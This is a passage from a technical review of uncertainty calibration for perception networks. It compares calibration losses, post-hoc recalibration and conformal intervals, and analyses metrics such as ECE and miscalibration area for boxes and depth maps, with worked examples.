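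The drawback is extra noise in the forecasts. Suppose a network always places a certain type of van 0.5 m too close and states $\sigma = 0.5$ m, so that its residual is +1 every time. If it instead adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 m to every prediction and states $\sigma = 2$ m, the van's residuals follow a Gaussian with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 1. The network is then almost calibrated for this van, but its typical error rises from 0.5 m to about 2.1 m. With an even larger spread, any network can satisfy the condition without using the image. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the NLL to reward sharpness.

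In tests on neighbourhood crime rates, giving more weight to the calibration term almost always improved calibration in the worst-calibrated group but made the forecasts less sharp. Recalibrating after training improved average calibration but did little for the worst group. In a simulation of bank lending, randomised forecasts earned the bank more when applicants exploited its mistakes, and less when they applied at random. A tracking filter usually has no one exploiting its mistakes, so the added noise would hurt its performance without bringing that benefit.

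On a small dataset, the combined loss also has the same weakness as the ordinary NLL. Liu and colleagues show that a flexible network can place each training label exactly at the stated $r$-quantile and shrink $\sigma$ towards zero. The calibration term stays at zero while the NLL decreases without limit. Drawing a new $r$ at every training step, as Zhao and colleagues do, doesn't prevent this, because a network that has memorised the label can compute the right mean for any $r$.

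### Comparing labels with simulated labels

Another approach is to use a more complete measure of the distance between distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works directly on two samples and does not require a fitted density. It depends on a kernel $k(a,b)$, a function that measures the similarity of two values, such as $\exp(-(a-b)^2/2w^2)$ with a chosen width $w$. If $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from one distribution, and $b$ and $b'$ from another, then

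$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b).$$

If the distributions are equal, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a suitable kernel, such as the one above, the result is zero only then, so MMD can detect differences in any moment.

In *Calibrated Reliable Regression using Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Cui, Hu and Zhu (2020) train a network with the NLL until it converges. They then draw one simulated label $\hat y_i$ from each predictive distribution and continue training with only the MMD between all the real labels and all the simulated ones.

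This version pools the labels rather than the standardised residuals, so, as Liu and colleagues observe, rearranging the predicted distributions among the inputs leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose half of the images show a car at about 10 m and half show one at about 50 m, both with errors of 1 m. A network that swaps the two predictions produces the same pool of simulated labels as a perfect one, so its MMD is zero. Pooling residuals, as f-Cal does, would expose the mistake, because the residuals are around +40 and −40 and $m$ is about 1,600.

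Differences between scenes can also hide a wrong $\sigma$. The overconfident camera has actual errors of 1.0 m and a stated $\sigma$ of 0.5 m. If its predicted distances have a standard deviation of 10 m across the dataset, the variance is 101 m² for the real labels and 100.25 m² for the simulated ones. In a batch of 1,000, chance changes the difference between these variances by about 0.7 m², roughly as much as the 0.75 m² caused by the wrong $\sigma$, even though $m = 4$.

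Cui and colleagues argue that, with a large enough sample, minimising the loss makes the stated quantiles correct on average. Their proof takes a loss of zero to mean that the stated and true distributions are equal, but a loss of zero implies this only for the pooled distributions. The swapped predictions are a counterexample because every real label lies far below or far above its own stated distribution. Half of the labels therefore fall below the stated quantile at every level, whether 10% or 90%.

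The NLL stage probably prevents this by providing starting weights that already match predictions to inputs. On time series, the MMD stage improved calibration. For hourly bike rentals, it reduced the average gap between stated confidence and observed coverage on test data from 0.054 with the NLL alone to 0.006. For road traffic, the gap fell from 0.102 to 0.017. The root mean squared error also improved slightly in both cases. Adjusting the NLL network's quantiles after training instead gave gaps of 0.042 for bike rentals and 0.032 for traffic. But the gap is calculated from coverage averaged over all test cases, so it would not reveal errors that cancel between groups.

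### Matching within similar cases

A kernel loss can avoid these weaknesses by comparing real and simulated labels only among similar cases. *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) shows that many definitions of calibration differ mainly in what counts as similar.

| What the loss compares | Among cases with the same | Resulting form of calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Real and simulated labels | (all cases together) | Average stated distribution equals the overall distribution |
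| Values of $u$ and uniform values | (all cases together) | Quantiles correct on average |
| Real and simulated labels | Stated distribution | Calibration in the strict sense |
| Real and simulated labels | Chosen group | Group calibration |
| Real and simulated labels | Features of the input | Local calibration |
| Real and simulated labels | Input | Individual calibration |

The loss of Cui and colleagues belongs in the first row. To move down the table, Marx and colleagues multiply the kernel for the labels by a second kernel for the conditioning variable $c$, which could be the stated distribution or a set of features. For a batch of $N$ examples, the estimate is

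$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k_c(c_i,c_j)\,\big[k(y_i,y_j)+k(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)-k(y_i,\hat y_j)-k(y_j,\hat y_i)\big].$$

Pairs with similar values of $c$ have a large weight, and dissimilar pairs contribute almost nothing. A simple choice of label kernel makes the effect visible. If the kernel is the product $z_i^2 z_j^2$, and one averages over all possible simulated labels, the bracket becomes $(z_i^2-1)(z_j^2-1)$. With $k_c = 1$ for every pair, the expected total is $(m-1)^2$, the main term in f-Cal. It is zero for the occluded and visible cars. If $k_c$ is instead 1 for pairs from the same group and 0 for all others, the expected total is

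$$\tfrac14(1.2-1)^2 + \tfrac14(0.8-1)^2 = 0.02,$$

so the two errors no longer cancel. The estimate is also unbiased, because it multiplies terms from different examples and never squares a batch average. The gradient bias of f-Cal on small batches therefore does not arise.

The choice of $c$ determines which errors such a loss detects. An uninformative network predicts the same distribution for every image, so conditioning on the predicted distribution changes nothing and the loss is still zero. The same problem arises with occluded and visible cars if the network predicts the same distributions for both. The mixture of their errors then has the right variance and almost the right shape. Conditioning on the predicted distribution reveals the error only if the network already gives occluded cars a different $\sigma$. Otherwise, $c$ has to include the group or features that indicate occlusion.

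Finer conditioning also leaves fewer pairs to compare. Marx and colleagues add the kernel term to the NLL and report that batches of 64 were large enough in their experiments. A batch of that size contains 2,016 pairs. If the images fall into 10 equally common types, about 200 of those pairs share a type. With 1,000 types, only about two do, so the one-label problem returns.

Marx and colleagues tested their penalty on five regression and five classification tasks with tabular data, and found that it gave better calibration, sharpness and decisions than recalibrating only after training. They did not test detectors or depth networks. They acknowledge that a penalty on the training data does not guarantee calibration on new data, and recommend recalibrating the trained network as well. *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2018) introduced an earlier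 loss of this kind for classifiers.

The same quantity can be used to test calibration on data not used in training. In *Calibration tests beyond classification*, Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022) pair each stated distribution with its real label and with a simulated one, then compare the two sets of pairs. The two kinds of pair have the same distribution exactly when the model is calibrated in the strict sense, so the test works even with a single label per stated distribution.

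Widmann and colleagues demonstrate this with a straight line fitted to 100 points and a Gaussian of constant width around it. On 50 new points, the stated quantiles looked nearly correct, but the test rejected calibration at the 5% level. In *Fast and scalable score-based kernel calibration tests*, Glaser, Widmann and colleagues (2023) later developed a version that still controls the false-alarm rate but doesn't need averages over simulated labels, which can take a lot of computation.

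### Learning the groups from the errors

Group matching requires someone to specify the groups. Wang, Wang and Zhan (2026) train a network to find them in *CondUQ*. Their method predicts the distribution of an existing perception system's errors without changing the system.

A small network takes the input or the system's internal features and assigns each case to one of $K$ groups. During training, the assignments are probabilities, which makes the loss differentiable. For each group $k$, the method fits a Gaussian to the errors and computes the KL divergence $D_k$ from a histogram of the errors to this Gaussian. The loss is the average of $(1+D_k)^2$ over the groups. If the errors have several components, the method projects them onto random directions and also averages over those directions.

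The idea is that mixing small and large errors produces heavy tails, so groups with Gaussian errors should contain cases of similar difficulty. An extra term rewards groups of similar size. In an ablation without this term, only 4 of the 12 groups received any cases, and one received 78% of them.

Once the groups are fixed, Wang and colleagues fit a new Gaussian to each group's errors on held-out data, or a mixture of Gaussians if a single one fits badly. A new case receives the error distribution of its group. This keeps $m$ close to 1 within every group, as long as new cases resemble the held-out ones. The batch-level comparison only forms the groups, and the scale comes from errors that did not influence the grouping.

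They tried the method on three systems:

| System | Cases | Groups | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS range errors from reflected signals | 1 million | 6 | Position error 18–22% lower along each axis |
| Camera rotation between two images | About 15 million image pairs | 12 | Fitted $\sigma$ from 0.16° to 5.62° |
| Predicted rotation of a pushed object | 8 million sequences | 12 | Fitted $\sigma$ at the fifth step from 6.12° to 99.48° |

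For GPS, the grouping network used only a satellite's elevation and signal strength. The groups with large errors consisted mainly of weak signals from satellites near the horizon, as expected from physics. Wang and colleagues then used the fitted variances as weights to locate a receiver from a full day of data recorded a year after the training data. The root mean square error along one axis was 0.270 m, down from 0.346 m with equal weights, and the other axes improved similarly. Of the three experiments, only this one tested whether the uncertainties improve a later estimate.

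The camera experiment is closest to the perception tasks of cars and robots. Reloc3r, a transformer network, estimates how a camera turned between two images, and the grouping network takes 2,048 of Reloc3r's internal features as input. The image pairs came from 1,006 scenes in ScanNet++. For rotation about one axis, the fitted $\sigma$ of the least certain group was about 35 times that of the most certain group. The errors within every group were much closer to Gaussian than the pooled errors.

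As a separate check, Wang and colleagues matched visual details between the images and calculated how precisely those matches determined the rotation. The precision was generally lower in groups with a larger fitted $\sigma$. The grouping network had therefore learned something about which image pairs are difficult, without being trained on labels for difficulty.

In the third experiment, a world model (a network that predicts how a scene will change) forecast the orientation of a T-shaped object over five steps. The largest fitted $\sigma$, for the hardest group, was 99.48°, close to the 104° standard deviation of an angle distributed uniformly over the full circle. The predictions for that group therefore gave little information about the orientation, and their errors remained far from Gaussian.

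Searching for Gaussian groups can still miss some miscalibration. If the occluded and visible cars have variance factors of 1.2 and 0.8, their pooled errors have a KL divergence from a Gaussian of only about 0.0003. In the camera experiment, the average divergence within the groups was 0.0037 even in the best setting. Separating these cars would therefore barely reduce the loss, and their errors could still cancel within a group.

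The camera results also don't show how well the method works in new places. Wang and colleagues split the data at random by image pair, not by scene, and paired each frame with up to 30 of its neighbours. The held-out pairs show the same rooms as the training pairs, often with one frame in common. The authors leave unfamiliar kinds of input to future work. Their only baseline is a single Gaussian for all errors, which any method that recognises difficult images should beat. A stronger test would compare CondUQ with a pose network that predicts its own $\sigma$ for every pair, using scenes absent from both training and fitting.

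## Recalibrating a trained model with held-out data

Recalibration corrects a trained network's predicted uncertainties without changing the network, using labelled examples held out from training. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for classifiers as fitting a function that maps the frozen model's predictions to corrected ones, then applying that function to every later prediction. Held-out labels are usually scarce, so engineers choose simple functions. For a Gaussian output, the simplest multiplies the variance by a constant.

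### One factor for all the variances

One way to recalibrate a trained model is to keep every mean unchanged, multiply every variance by $c$, and choose the $c$ that minimises the NLL on $N$ held-out cases. As with the training set, the average loss is $\tfrac12(\log c + m_h/c)$ plus a constant, where $m_h$ is the mean squared z of the held-out cases. The loss is lowest at $c = m_h$, which is usually above 1 because the means were not fitted to the noise in these labels.

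In *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) derive this result and call the method σ scaling. Feng and colleagues call it temperature scaling, the name used when calibrating classifiers. They divide each variance by a temperature $T$, so the best $T$ is $1/m_h$, and fit a separate $T$ for each of the six box variables.

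Here is the calculation for four held-out distances:

| Stated σ | Error | $z$ | $z^2$ | Corrected σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 1.0 m | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.6 m |
| 1.0 m | −1.5 m | −1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 m |
| 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 m |
| 2.0 m | −1.0 m | −0.5 | 0.25 | 3.0 m |

The average of $z^2$ is 2.25, so the correction multiplies every variance by 2.25 and every standard deviation by 1.5. Four cases are far too few in practice. For Gaussian residuals, the relative standard error of $m_h$ is about $\sqrt{2/N}$. With 1,000 independent residuals it is 4.5%, which makes the corrected σ uncertain by about 2%.

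Temperature scaling is itself a constraint across many examples, because $m_h$ depends on the whole held-out set. It sets f-Cal's main term, $(m-1)^2$, to zero on held-out residuals instead of on training residuals.

Laves and colleagues trained three networks on each of four medical tasks, such as estimating a person's age from hand scans or locating a surgical instrument. They stopped training when the squared error on validation data no longer improved, and fitted the factor on the same data. The fitted factors for the aleatoric standard deviations ranged from 1.46 to 6.07, so all twelve networks were overconfident. Adding epistemic variance from Monte Carlo dropout lowered the factors to between 1.26 and 3.98. Before the correction, one network's 90% intervals for age contained about half of the true ages.

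### When one factor makes calibration worse

After scaling, the 99% intervals of Laves and colleagues contained about 99% of the labels, but some of their lower-level intervals were too wide. A few very large residuals can cause this, because $m_h$ averages squares. Suppose 99% of the standardised residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1% have a standard deviation of 30. Then $m_h \approx 10$, and scaling multiplies every σ by about 3.2. This raises the share of labels inside the nominal 50% interval from 49.5% to 96%.

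This can happen with real detectors. *CRUDE* (Zelikman, Healy and colleagues, 2020) recalibrated the boxes of nine pre-trained detectors on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. Each correction was fitted on half of 5,000 predicted boxes, and the other half was used to measure the root mean square gap between stated and observed cumulative frequencies. A Gaussian correction, which shifts the residuals as well as scaling them, increased the gap for five of the nine detectors. For one of these, the average stated spread rose from 0.004 to 0.113 and the gap grew from 0.136 to 0.172. Heavy-tailed errors would explain the result.

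Feng and colleagues had more success with their LiDAR detector. On KITTI data not used to train the detector or fit the correction, temperature scaling reduced the average ECE over the six box variables from 0.167 to 0.062.

### Isotonic regression

A more flexible correction adjusts the predicted cumulative probabilities. It computes the probability integral transform $u = F(y)$ for each held-out case, then the fraction of cases with $u \le p$ for each level $p$. Isotonic regression fits a function $g$ to these fractions, requiring only that $g$ never decreases. For a new input, the corrected cumulative distribution is $g(F(y))$.

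In the earlier mixture of 1 m and 3 m errors, the network predicts a σ of 1.34 m for every case. About 20% of labels fall below the predicted 25% quantile, so $g(0.25) \approx 0.20$. Since $g$ reaches 0.25 at about 0.29, the corrected lower quartile is the network's 29% quantile, which lies 0.73 m below the mean instead of 0.90 m. Given enough data, the same procedure corrects a wrong scale, a constant bias in standardised units or a wrong tail, but only on average over all cases. It reduced the average ECE of the LiDAR detector's box variables to about 0.01.

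The corrected distribution $g(F(y))$ is generally not Gaussian and may be skewed or have several peaks, which is awkward for a Kalman filter because it represents each measurement by a mean and a variance. An isotonic fit is also a step function, so without smoothing the distribution has jumps instead of a density. An engineer could pass on only the mean and variance of the corrected distribution, but this would discard the correction to its shape and might move the mean. Feng and colleagues consider it highly desirable to keep the Gaussian form for tracking. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, extends recalibration so that its output is again a parametric distribution. He reports significantly better tracking after recalibration, in experiments covering both class confidence and box positions.

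Very overconfident networks also cause a numerical problem. In double-precision arithmetic, $\Phi(z)$ rounds to exactly 1 for every residual above about 8.3, so $g$ gives the same output for an error of 10 stated deviations as for one of 50. CRUDE avoids this by storing the held-out residuals. If $z_p$ is their $p$-quantile, the corrected quantile for a new input is $\mu + \sigma z_p$. On the nine COCO detectors, CRUDE left a gap of 0.011 to 0.013, compared with 0.012 to 0.091 for recalibrating the stated probabilities. Its distributions were also narrower for seven of the nine.

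### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces an interval with guaranteed coverage instead of a corrected distribution. The split version needs one held-out set and no retraining. For a box edge or a depth, it works as follows.

1. Compute a score for each of $n$ held-out cases, either $|y-\mu|$ or, to let the width vary with the input, $|y-\mu|/\sigma$.
2. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of misses. Call it $\hat q$.
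3. For a new input, output $\mu \pm \hat q$ with the first score or $\mu \pm \hat q\,\sigma$ with the second.

With the second score, the guarantee is

$$P\big(|Y-\mu| \le \hat q\,\sigma\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The coverage guarantee holds if the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) notes that this is a weaker condition than requiring the cases to be independent and identically distributed. Take $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, so that $k = 90$. The new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so its chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest held-out score is at least 90%. The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or on how good the network is.

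The network's σ does not have to be calibrated either. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026) explains that the procedure learns the multiplier that gives a rough uncertainty signal its proper scale. If a network doubled every σ, all the scores and $\hat q$ would halve, and the intervals would not change.

The second score is $|z|$. With this score, conformal prediction multiplies $σ$ by a constant computed from held-out residuals, as temperature scaling does, but the constant is a quantile of $|z|$ rather than the root mean square of $z$. In the earlier example with rare large residuals, the conformal 90% interval extends $1.69σ$ to either side of the prediction, compared with $5.2σ$ after temperature scaling. However, the conformal constant is valid for only one coverage level and does not provide the variance that a filter needs.

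The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026), a study from outside vision, points out that intervals can be much too wide in some cases and too narrow in others even when average coverage is correct. Conformal intervals would therefore leave the errors of the occluded and visible cars uncorrected.

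For depth maps, the choice of unit matters too. Pixels from one room share the same camera and lighting, so a million pixels from five rooms provide little evidence about a sixth. If the scene is the unit, a 90% guarantee requires at least nine calibration scenes. *Sharp First-Hit Identification from Finite Depth Samples* (2026) notes in a test plan for learned depth models that, with only five scenes, the formula requires the sixth smallest score, which does not exist.

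### Conformal intervals for boxes

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, applied both scores to a camera-based detector trained with the NLL. They treated the four box coordinates separately, with $\alpha = 0.1$. If each coordinate's interval misses at most 10% of the time, at least one of the four misses at most 40% of the time, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 60%. A 90% guarantee for the box would require 97.5% for each coordinate.

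The table gives the observed coverage of whole boxes, averaged over 100 random splits, and the overlap between the true box and the outer edge of the interval. The overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area, so wide intervals lower it.

| Dataset | Score | Box coverage | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Error | 75% | 75.0% |
| | Error divided by σ | 72% | 80.4% |
| BDD | Error | 74% | 43.2% |
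| | Error divided by σ | 72% | 46.2% |
| CODA | Error | 72% | 44.8% |
| | Error divided by σ | 70% | 50.6% |

Coverage exceeded 60% everywhere. Independent misses would have given about 66%, so errors on different edges of the same box tend to occur together. Dividing by σ gave tighter intervals at slightly lower coverage. It also improved the interval score, which penalises both width and misses, by 8% to 18%. Recalibrating σ with isotonic regression before the conformal step changed the overlap by less than one percentage point. This is plausible because a common factor in σ cancels, so only the relative sizes of the σ values matter.

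*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict the interval widths from 13 features of each box, such as its position, area and detector confidence. A conformal factor then rescales the widths. On COCO, BDD100K and Cityscapes, the average interval was 46% to 54% narrower than with standard conformal prediction, at about 90% coverage. But the training targets were 90% coverage for small objects and 85% for large ones, so the average does not apply to every size. Such intervals also exist only for detected objects, so a missed pedestrian does not count against the coverage.

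### Global and input-dependent corrections

Scaling every σ by a single constant does not change how the network ranks its cases by uncertainty. If the network gives a foggy street too small a σ relative to a sunny one, scaling does not correct that.

*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven networks that predict a 3D point and a confidence for every pixel. Across 13 datasets, the uncertainty implied by the confidence was wrong by a median factor of 2.4. It was usually too small, and it was least accurate for the most confident pixels. A single multiplier could not correct that trend, so Deng and colleagues modelled the error as $a\,\sigma^b$, where $\sigma$ is the implied uncertainty and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each network and dataset. The median $b$ was 0.65, which means that when the implied uncertainty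 doubled, the error grew by only 57%.

This correction brought coverage close to its target for each dataset as a whole, but coverage was still off by more than five percentage points in two thirds of the held-out scenes. Only a correction fitted to each scene's own true geometry reached the target for individual scenes, and a robot in use does not have that geometry.

Corrections can also be fitted to groups of cases, such as those CondUQ learns, as a middle ground between one global constant and one per scene. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) examines separate variance factors for bins of cases with similar stated uncertainty. By the same derivation as before, the best factor for each bin is its mean squared z. Ries and colleagues fitted a separate conformal constant for each object class, which improved the interval score of the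 scaled intervals on KITTI by another 8%. However, each group needs its own labels, and several of their classes had fewer than the roughly 1,000 cases recommended for a stable constant.

### Costs compared with changing the loss

| Method | Held-out labels | Output | Effect on predicted means | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | About 1,000 independent cases for 2% precision in σ | Gaussian | None | Overall scale |
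| Isotonic regression | More, for a whole curve | Usually non-Gaussian | None, but the corrected distribution may have another mean | All quantiles, on average |
| Split conformal prediction | At least 9 for a 90% interval, preferably many more | Interval for one level | None | Coverage at that level, on average |
| Batch-level loss (f-Cal) | None | Gaussian in the main version | Can improve or worsen them | Two moments of the training residuals |

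A simple correction can work with few labels. Feng and colleagues found that both temperature scaling and isotonic regression still worked well with 1% of their recalibration data. With 0.4%, isotonic regression became much worse but temperature scaling did not. On Laves and colleagues' smallest dataset, which had 600 validation images, a small recalibration network raised one model's calibration error from 0.21 to 0.38, whereas a single scaling factor lowered it to 0.15. Labels held out for recalibration can't be used to train the mean. Cross-fitting avoids this but requires several training runs.

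Recalibration cannot make a predicted box or depth more accurate, but a new training loss can. The per-example calibration loss of Feng and colleagues raised average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 78.3% to 81.8% on moderately difficult KITTI cars. Combining this loss with isotonic regression reduced the average ECE of the box variables to 0.005, lower than with either method alone.

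All three corrections assume that later cases resemble the held-out ones. When Feng and colleagues applied temperatures fitted on KITTI to nuScenes, a driving dataset with different locations, weather and sensors, the ECE fell from 0.218 to 0.126. Refitting with 1% of the nuScenes data reduced it to 0.078. Deng and colleagues fitted their constants without the target dataset and reduced the median factor from 2.4 to 1.35. A correction can therefore remain useful on other data, but the conformal guarantee no longer applies. Ries and colleagues trained their detector on BDD but fitted the conformal constant on CODA itself, so their CODA result does not test whether a correction works on other data.

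## How calibration is measured on boxes and depth maps

The ECE values Feng and colleagues report for their LiDAR detector can't be compared with those of Bhatt and colleagues, because the two groups compute different quantities under the same name. Some other common measures test only how well a network ranks its errors, and several detection scores don't use the predicted σ at all. For detectors, the result also depends on how the evaluator matches predicted boxes to real objects, since only a matched box has an error.

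### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against predicted probability, so a calibrated network's curve lies on the diagonal. The overconfident camera from earlier predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 m, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1.0 m, and its nominal 90% intervals contain only 59% of the labels. Its curve therefore passes through (0.9, 0.59), well below the diagonal.

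Feng and colleagues describe a calibration curve below the diagonal as overconfident, while Bhatt and colleagues describe one above it that way. Swapping the axes mirrors the curve across the diagonal and would turn one rule into the other, so the correct interpretation depends on which quantity is on each axis.

Neither rule works for a whole curve of one-sided quantiles. When σ is too small everywhere, the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. Most of the LiDAR detector's box variables showed this pattern.

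### The calibration error in f-Cal

Bhatt and colleagues divide the stated distribution into $S$ bins of equal probability and count the outcomes in each. If $f_s$ is the share of outcomes in bin $s$, their calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} f_s\,\left|f_s-\frac1S\right|.$$

The ECE weights each bin's gap by the bin's observed frequency, so an empty bin adds nothing. Suppose the two outermost of ten bins are empty and the other eight each contain 12.5% of the outcomes. The empty bins have the largest gaps, 0.1 each, but the ECE is only $8\times0.125\times0.025 = 0.025$.

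With $S$ bins, the ECE reaches its maximum of $1-1/S$ when every outcome falls in the same bin. Bhatt and colleagues report scores of 0.999 for some depth networks, which requires at least several hundred bins. At such scores, the ECE is nearly the same for a bad network and a much worse one.

The ECE also depends on the number of bins, $S$. With ten times as many bins, each share and each gap is about ten times smaller, so each term is about a hundred times smaller, while the sum has only ten times as many terms. For mild miscalibration, the ECE therefore falls roughly in proportion to $1/S$, so a low value means little unless the number of bins is known.

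Bhatt and colleagues apply the formula in two ways. ECE(z) compares the standardised residuals with a standard normal distribution. ECE(q) compares sums of $K$ squared standardised residuals with a chi-squared distribution, and is much more sensitive to errors in scale. With $K = 75$, a true variance 33% above the stated one raises the average sum by about 24.5, or two standard deviations of the chi-squared distribution. Yet the stated σ is only 13% too small, and a nominal 90% interval still contains about 85% of the labels.

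A relative error $\varepsilon$ in the variance moves the average sum by $\varepsilon\sqrt{K/2}$ standard deviations, so a larger $K$ makes the same network look worse. This sensitivity can help detect small errors, but ECE(q) does not measure how much those errors would matter to a filter or planner.

ECE(q) also favours f-Cal in comparisons, because f-Cal trains on the mean and variance of the same sums. The test data are still new, but only f-Cal was trained to optimise the quantity being measured. The sums also fail to detect the same problems as the loss, such as half-normal residuals.

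Bhatt and colleagues attribute the high ECE(q) values in depth estimation to dependence between neighbouring pixels. Whether this explanation holds depends on how they form the sums. If each sum draws its residuals at random from the whole test set, neighbours rarely appear together, and the distribution of the sums depends almost entirely on the mean and variance of $z^2$. Dependence would matter if each sum came from one image or a small batch, because some images are harder than others.

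### Miscalibration area

The miscalibration area (MCA) summarises a reliability diagram for centred intervals. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, use it to evaluate 3D boxes from cameras and LiDAR. If $\hat c(p)$ is the share of labels inside the nominal interval of probability $p$, then

$$\mathrm{MCA} = \int_0^1 |\hat c(p)-p|\,dp.$$

For the overconfident camera, the nominal 50% interval extends 0.34 m to either side of the prediction and contains 26% of the labels, a gap of 0.24. The gap is 0.32 at the 80% level and 0.31 at the 90% level. Averaging the gap over all levels gives an area of 0.205, out of a possible 0.5.

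A camera that output 2.0 m instead of 1.0 m would have the same area, so the sign of the gap must also be reported. The area is also zero for half-normal residuals, because the intervals are centred. The mean of $z$ or a one-sided reliability diagram would show the bias in these residuals.

The table applies several definitions to the same Gaussian errors.

| Measure | Stated σ 10% too small | Stated σ half its proper size |
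|---|---|---|
| ECE(z) in *f-Cal*, 10 bins | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| ECE(z) in *f-Cal*, 100 bins | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| ECE(q) in *f-Cal*, $K = 75$, 10 bins | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| ECE of Feng and colleagues, 10 levels | 0.015 | 0.089 |
| Miscalibration area | 0.034 | 0.205 |

Feng and colleagues weight the gaps between stated and observed one-sided cumulative probabilities. These gaps do not shrink as the number of levels grows. In *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024), Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues square the gaps before adding them, which gives yet another scale.

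### Stated spread against actual error

Another check groups cases by their stated σ and compares each group's root mean stated variance with its root mean squared error. This comes closer to the strict definition of calibration than pooling all cases, because it tests large and small stated uncertainties separately. But it tests only the size of the errors, not the shape of their distribution.

Suppose a depth network predicts σ = 0.5 m for half of its pixels and σ = 2.0 m for the other half, and the actual errors are 0.6 m and 1.5 m. The mean squared z is $m = (1.44+0.56)/2 = 1.00$, so the overall scale looks right. But comparing σ with the actual error in each group shows that the network is overconfident where σ is small and underconfident where it is large.

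Some researchers rescale the uncertainties before making this plot. *BEACON* (Ray and Jug, 2026), a method for restoring microscope images, fits a straight line from predicted spread to actual error and then assesses how well the rescaled spread matches the error. In the depth example, the line $0.3 + 0.6\,\sigma$ would change 0.5 m to 0.6 m and 2.0 m to 1.5 m. The plot would then show perfect agreement, but for the corrected uncertainties rather than the ones the network predicted.

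Averaging the gaps over the groups gives the uncertainty calibration error (UCE), one of several regression measures that Küppers covers. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) uses a normalised version for depth, on the grounds that finding regions of high error matters more than the exact unit. Normalising is reasonable for flagging bad pixels, but sensor fusion needs σ in metres.

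### Scores that combine calibration and sharpness

For Gaussian outputs, the average test NLL is

$$\overline{\log\sigma} + \frac m2 + \frac12\log 2\pi.$$

The first term rewards sharpness and the second penalises residuals that are large relative to the predicted σ. Ignoring the constant, a calibrated network scores 0.50 if its errors are 1 m and 1.19 if they are 2 m. A network with errors of 1 m that predicts a σ of 0.6 m scores 0.88. It has a better score than the calibrated network with 2 m errors even though its $m$ is 2.78, so a lower NLL does not by itself show better calibration.

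The NLL is also sensitive to rare failures. A single residual of $z = 100$ among 1,000 raises the average NLL by 5. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues trained an ensemble on synthetic data with a gap in the inputs and tested it across the gap. Its NLL was 36.4, compared with −1.6 for the true distribution, while its calibration error was only 0.015. The severity of the errors inside the gap was much clearer from the NLL than from the pooled calibration error.

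Changing the units from metres to centimetres adds $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to the NLL for each output, so NLL values are comparable only on the same targets in the same units.

For whole boxes, *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (2021) uses the energy score. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the stated box distribution and $y$ is the true box, the score is

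$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

A lower energy score is better, and the true distribution has the lowest expected score. For large errors, the energy score grows in proportion to the error, while the Gaussian NLL grows with the square of the error, so a few bad boxes dominate the energy score less. The paper estimates the energy score from 1,000 random draws per object.

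### Sparsification curves for depth

Depth papers often report a sparsification curve. The evaluator removes the pixels with the largest predicted σ, recomputes the mean error of the remaining pixels, and repeats until none are left. If σ is informative, the curve falls. For the oracle curve, the evaluator removes the pixels with the largest actual errors first, which is the best possible order.

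Suppose four pixels have errors of 4, 2, 1 and 1 m and predicted σ of 2, 3, 1 and 1 m. Removing the pixel with the largest σ leaves a mean error of 2.0 m, while the oracle, which removes the pixel with the largest error, leaves 1.33 m. After a second removal, both leave 1.0 m. Multiplying every σ by ten would not change the order of removal or the curve, so sparsification tests how well σ ranks the errors but not whether σ is calibrated.

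The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) summarises the gap. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \frac{E_\sigma(\alpha)-E_*(\alpha)}{E(0)}\,d\alpha,$$

where $E_\sigma(\alpha)$ is the mean absolute error after removing the fraction $\alpha$ with the largest σ, $E_*(\alpha)$ is the oracle's value, and $E(0)$ is the mean error of all the pixels. A related measure, the area under the random gain (AURG), compares the network's curve with random removal instead.

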